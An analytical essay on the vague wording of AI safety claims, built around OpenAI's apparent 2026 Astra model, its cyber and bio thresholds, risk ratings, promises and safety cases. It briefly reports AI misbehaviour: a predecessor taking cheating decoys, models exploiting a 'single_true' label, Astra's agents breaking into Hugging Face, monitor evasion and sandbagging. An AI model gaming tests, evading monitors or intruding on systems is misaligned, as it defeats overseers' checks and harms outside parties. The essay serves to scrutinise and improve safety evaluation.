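On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A reader might take "cannot rule out" as a report on the evidence, an estimate of probability or a precaution. The contradiction test suggests that the phrase itself only reports on the evidence, because a speaker could add "but it is very unlikely" or "but we are taking no precautions" without contradiction. The phrase is vague rather than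 ambiguous, because it has no sharp boundary for how strong the evidence must be to rule something out.

A company that had never tested a model could truthfully use the same words. OpenAI, however, cited several days of internal tests and expert opinions, and said Astra's performance was "strong enough" that it could not exclude the Critical level. It was therefore reporting some positive evidence as well as a lack of proof. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but it gave no probability that the model had reached the Critical level.

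An official deciding whether hospitals need extra protection would want to know the probability that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could have used the same words whether it thought that probability was 5% or 60%. Readers cannot learn from one model which probability the phrase means. If a developer used it about twenty models, readers could take it to mean about 5% if one turned out to be Critical, or 60% if twelve did.

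Very little evidence could count against the August statement. Even if later tests had shown that Astra fell well short of Critical, the statement would still have been true on 7 August. To refute it, a critic would have to show that OpenAI already had results that ruled out the Critical level by that date. A critic could do that only if OpenAI had at least specified which tests it was relying on and what scores would have ruled that level out.

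OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Taken strictly, that would mean testing could never rule anything out. In practice, "ruled out" means something weaker than "proved impossible". The framework lets the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, conclude that a model is below a threshold if its scores on automated tests stay under limits chosen in advance.

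Journalists and OpenAI soon restated the claim. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called it a "designation", although OpenAI had not yet designated the model. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "determined" that Astra "may have" this level of capability. Determining that a model may have a capability is much the same as being unable to rule it out, though "determined" sounds firmer.

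OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026): "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." Unlike the August statement, this one would be false if Astra fell short of the threshold, so a tester who knows what the threshold is can try to refute it.

### What "Critical" means

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system has extra defences. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

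The condition about exploits has two readings, much like "every AI model fails on some prompt". The model may have to produce the whole range of exploits, from mild to devastating, in each of many systems, or only across all the systems together. "Many" and "hardened" are vague on both readings. It is also unclear how much help counts as intervention, since somebody has to choose a target and set up the model's tools.

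In September, OpenAI explained the threshold more simply as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This version is easier to satisfy than the official definition, because a model that needs guidance on one step in ten would still meet it, even though a person has intervened. It also leaves out "all severity levels", so a tester who relied on it could conclude that a model meets the threshold when it does not meet the official definition.

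The evidence for the designation was substantial. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine (the part of a browser that runs a web page's code). But the threshold concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also acknowledges in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one. OpenAI then built a test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

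These examples are a borderline case of "many" systems, and OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met. The vagueness does little harm here because the company chose the more cautious verdict, which would have led to some delay and expense if it was wrong. Before a developer uses the same evidence to call a model "not Critical", it should have to publish which systems count, how many of them the model must break into, and what help people may give it.

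### "Treated as High"

The High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make known weapons. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what they could have got from tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore specifies the people, the weapons and the baseline for comparison, and only "meaningful" is vague.

OpenAI tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work. It set a limit for each set, based mostly on how well experts had done. Astra refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI also calculated its scores counting refusals as correct answers.

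| Test | Limit | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reported that Astra had exceeded three of the four limits. That is true only if refusals count as correct answers; otherwise Astra exceeded two. Counting refusals as correct is reasonable for a cautious estimate of the model's knowledge, because an attacker may get past them. It would be a poor way to measure how much help an ordinary user gets.

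OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change this. But in the summary of the same chapter, OpenAI wrote that it "determined that Astra reaches" the High level. These are different claims. If a laboratory study found that Astra gave novices no useful help, it would refute the claim that Astra is High, but it would still be true that OpenAI had treated Astra as High. Writing "we treat Astra as High" in both places would remove the confusion.

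A model can also give dangerous help without crossing a particular threshold. In OpenAI's framework, the Critical level in biology covers models that enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat and models that can make a biological weapon without human help. Suppose a company says that its model "significantly" helps well-funded attackers but has not crossed its threshold for new weapons. The two statements are consistent if the help is with weapons that already exist. If the help is with new weapons, both can be true only if "significantly" means less help than the threshold requires. A reader can't tell which applies until the company says who gets the help, what they are trying to make, what they could do without the model and how much difference the model makes.

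### What a risk rating rates

"Low risk" leaves out even more. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". This at least names what is at risk, but it leaves open whether the risk comes from criminals or from the model's own actions, whether the safeguards are switched on, and how long a period the rating covers.

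These gaps matter most when readers compare two ratings. Suppose a company rates one model's risk as "very low" and its successor's as "low". The successor may be more dangerous. The ratings could also differ because the company rated the older model with its safeguards and the newer one without them, or because it added a hazard to the list it assesses. The number of users may also have grown, which raises total risk even if risk per user stays the same.

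Before comparing the ratings, a tester needs to know that both cover the same hazard, safeguards, users and period. She also needs a numerical range beside each word, because people understand verbal probabilities so differently.

Safety statements also leave unclear whether a rating describes what a model can do or what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls these capabilities and propensities. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but still refuse to do so.

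Astra is a better hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is more dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with decoys that offered a way to cheat. Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests, but Astra never did. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, however, according to OpenAI. "Astra is safer than Sol" is therefore probably false if "safer" means less capable of harm, supported by these tests if it means less inclined to misbehave, and false if it means easier to catch misbehaving. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

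Britain's AI Security Institute described the scope of its findings more carefully, in statements that are each easy to check. It said that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, that the institute had not tested whether Astra did so, and that it was making no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### A fivefold speed-up

One threshold in OpenAI's framework contains a number but still has two readings. A sign that a model has reached the Critical level in self-improvement is that it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what equal progress took in 2024. The framework's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also last for "several months".

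Suppose a company now takes four weeks, but would take only eight without AI because it has also bought many more computers. Progress is five times as fast as in 2024, but AI accounts for only a doubling. The word "causes" suggests that only the doubling counts, while the comparison with 2024 suggests that the full fivefold increase does. A threshold of "a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI" would settle which one counts, and this company's acceleration would be exactly at that threshold.

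But nobody can observe the eight weeks, because the company did use AI. If the work would have taken seven weeks without AI, progress was only 1.75 times as fast with it, and the company is below the threshold. If it would have taken ten, progress was 2.5 times as fast. Anyone who adopts such a threshold should therefore decide beforehand how to estimate the time without AI, what counts as equal progress and how many months count as "sustained".

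### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI released Astra because it believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong critic calls this standard "super vague" and says it would fit any level of danger equally well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the framework contains stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice.

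OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff must choose a measure for each safeguard and the level it must reach, but the framework gives no general figure for "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's capabilities, the possible harm, the safeguards and the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. Its judgment of the same safeguards could therefore change from one year to another.

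In September OpenAI reported that Astra had refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The result is precise and the improvement is large, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so a reader cannot tell how close Astra came to failing. If OpenAI published the minimum level it chose in advance for each safeguard, a result below that level would count against the claim.

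### Promises

Someone can keep or break a promise, but it is not true or false in the way a claim is. To test a promise, we need to know what would trigger it and what conduct would break it.

In the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of models that are Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the summer of 2026, the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, it restarted a large training run that it had held back.

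Whether this was consistent with the promise depends on what triggers a halt. If the trigger is OpenAI's own finding that a model is Critical, the duty to halt began on 1 September at the earliest, when the company also announced that its safeguards were sufficient. If the trigger is the model actually being Critical, the duty may have begun weeks earlier, when OpenAI could only say that it "cannot rule out" that level. In that case, OpenAI would have kept its promise only if it had already specified the necessary safeguards, and the September post gives no date for that. "Specified" is also weaker than "put in place", since a company can specify safeguards that it has not yet built.

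The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this "rigorously" and judge that the change does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but they need more information to judge the rest.

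A company might also promise to pause an unsafe project only if it has a "significant lead" over its rivals. "Lead" could refer to test scores, months of progress or products on sale, and a company could be ahead on one measure and behind on another. "Significant" is vague whichever measure is used. If the company also measures its own lead, it can avoid ever having to pause. To make the promise testable, the company would have to name the measure, the rivals, the size of the lead and the person who decides.

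Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation practices. Some of the framework's wording supports them. For instance, OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators only if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". But OpenAI's duty to announce any relaxation of safeguards has no such exception.

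### Splitting "safe" into smaller claims

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, advises them to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive words where they add no useful information. Readers tend to take such words as a guarantee that there is no risk. The guide recommends naming the objective instead, for example "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, a developer could replace "safe model" with "model that refuses requests for malicious code".

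No single replacement for "safe" covers everything people want from the word, so a developer who wants to defend the broader claim has to break it into parts. A safety case does this through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case: claims, each of which is either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

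Safety claims can be sorted into three types, which can overlap: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. A developer might claim that a chatbot refuses 99% of the requests on a certain list (assertion), has no access to the internet (constraint) and cannot write a zero-day exploit (capability). Each claim would need a different kind of evidence. A tester would count refusals for the first, inspect the network for the second, and have experts make a determined attempt to get an exploit out of the chatbot for the third.

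OpenAI's framework lists claims that a developer could use in this way. The table applies three of them to the broad claim that criminals cannot cause severe harm with a model, and adds a result that would count against each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to help, even when users try to trick it | Testers repeatedly get a working attack |
| Monitors stop criminals before the harm becomes too great | Testers posing as criminals finish an attack before anyone intervenes |
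| People with access will not misuse it | Investigators trace an attack to an approved user |

The argument that connects these claims also needs testing. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of malicious requests and monitors catch 90% of all malicious use. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 0.85% of malicious requests succeed. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitors. If the monitors catch only half of the requests the model fails to refuse, 4.25% succeed, five times as many. Testers therefore need to measure what share of those requests the monitors catch.

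A safety case cannot remove all vagueness, since its top-level claim still uses the phrase "acceptably safe". A safety case for AI also goes out of date faster than one for a bridge. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a business may rely on another company's model, which can change without notice. Each claim therefore has to specify the version it covers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release.

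### A proposal for reproducible claims

Outsiders can check a safety case only if they can see the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues think the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. But the company blacked out important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its safety claims.

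They propose new rules for NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. Authors would have to list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope, the materials needed to check it and any reason it might not hold in real use. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" would not count as a safety claim by itself, but it would if the authors used it to argue that the model was ready for release. The rules would also apply to any paper that included a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, even if its authors drew no bold conclusions.

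How strong a claim the authors could make would depend on how much they shared.

| Access to the materials | When it applies | What authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Anything the evidence supports |
| Confidential, for approved reviewers | Publication would be dangerous | Strong claims, with qualifications |
| None | Even confidential review is not feasible | Background only, not "below the threshold" or "fit for release" |

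The two newly discovered flaws in the Astra case could be reviewed confidentially until the software's makers repair them. But the proposed rules would apply only to conference papers, and OpenAI announced its verdict on Astra in posts and a system card. A reproducible test can also measure the wrong thing, as a count of answers containing "hibiscus" would. Of the proposed requirements, the statement of scope would do the most to prevent this, because authors would have to choose one reading of their claim.

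### Why developers keep thresholds loose

Developers have good reasons not to publish an exact number for everything. A number may be premature, because nobody yet knows which test results predict real harm. In Astra's system card, OpenAI repeatedly admits that it is difficult to set limits for its new biology tests, and says it consulted 14 outside experts about them. It also explains why it is dropping an older test in which the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the models how many would bind, but some early versions of the model worked it out from a label containing "single_true". If OpenAI had publicly promised to rely on that test for years, it would have had to keep a faulty measure or appear to be changing its standards to suit itself.

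Other developers revise their definitions too. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of level to its framework.

Exact thresholds also encourage gaming. A developer can adjust a model until it scores just below the threshold, or train it on the published questions. The model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a list of the laboratory problems on which a model is most helpful to someone making a virus.

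These are reasons to keep some details from the public, but not to leave them undecided. A developer can give an auditor a sealed and dated copy of its thresholds before testing starts, and publish a replacement openly if a test proves faulty. The auditor could then check:

- whether the developer applied the thresholds it had recorded, and counted refusals in the same way for every model
- whether the confidential results support the sentence that the developer published, including words such as "meets" or "treated as"
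- whether two ratings that readers will compare cover the same hazards, safeguards and users
- when the condition for each promise was met, and what the developer did next

The auditor could report that "the published sentence is stronger than the evidence" without publishing any dangerous prompts or revealing the evidence. She would need the original records, because the developer's summary could contain the same mistakes as its announcement. She would also need a right to inspect without being invited, since under a rule like OpenAI's the developer decides which models warrant outside testing.
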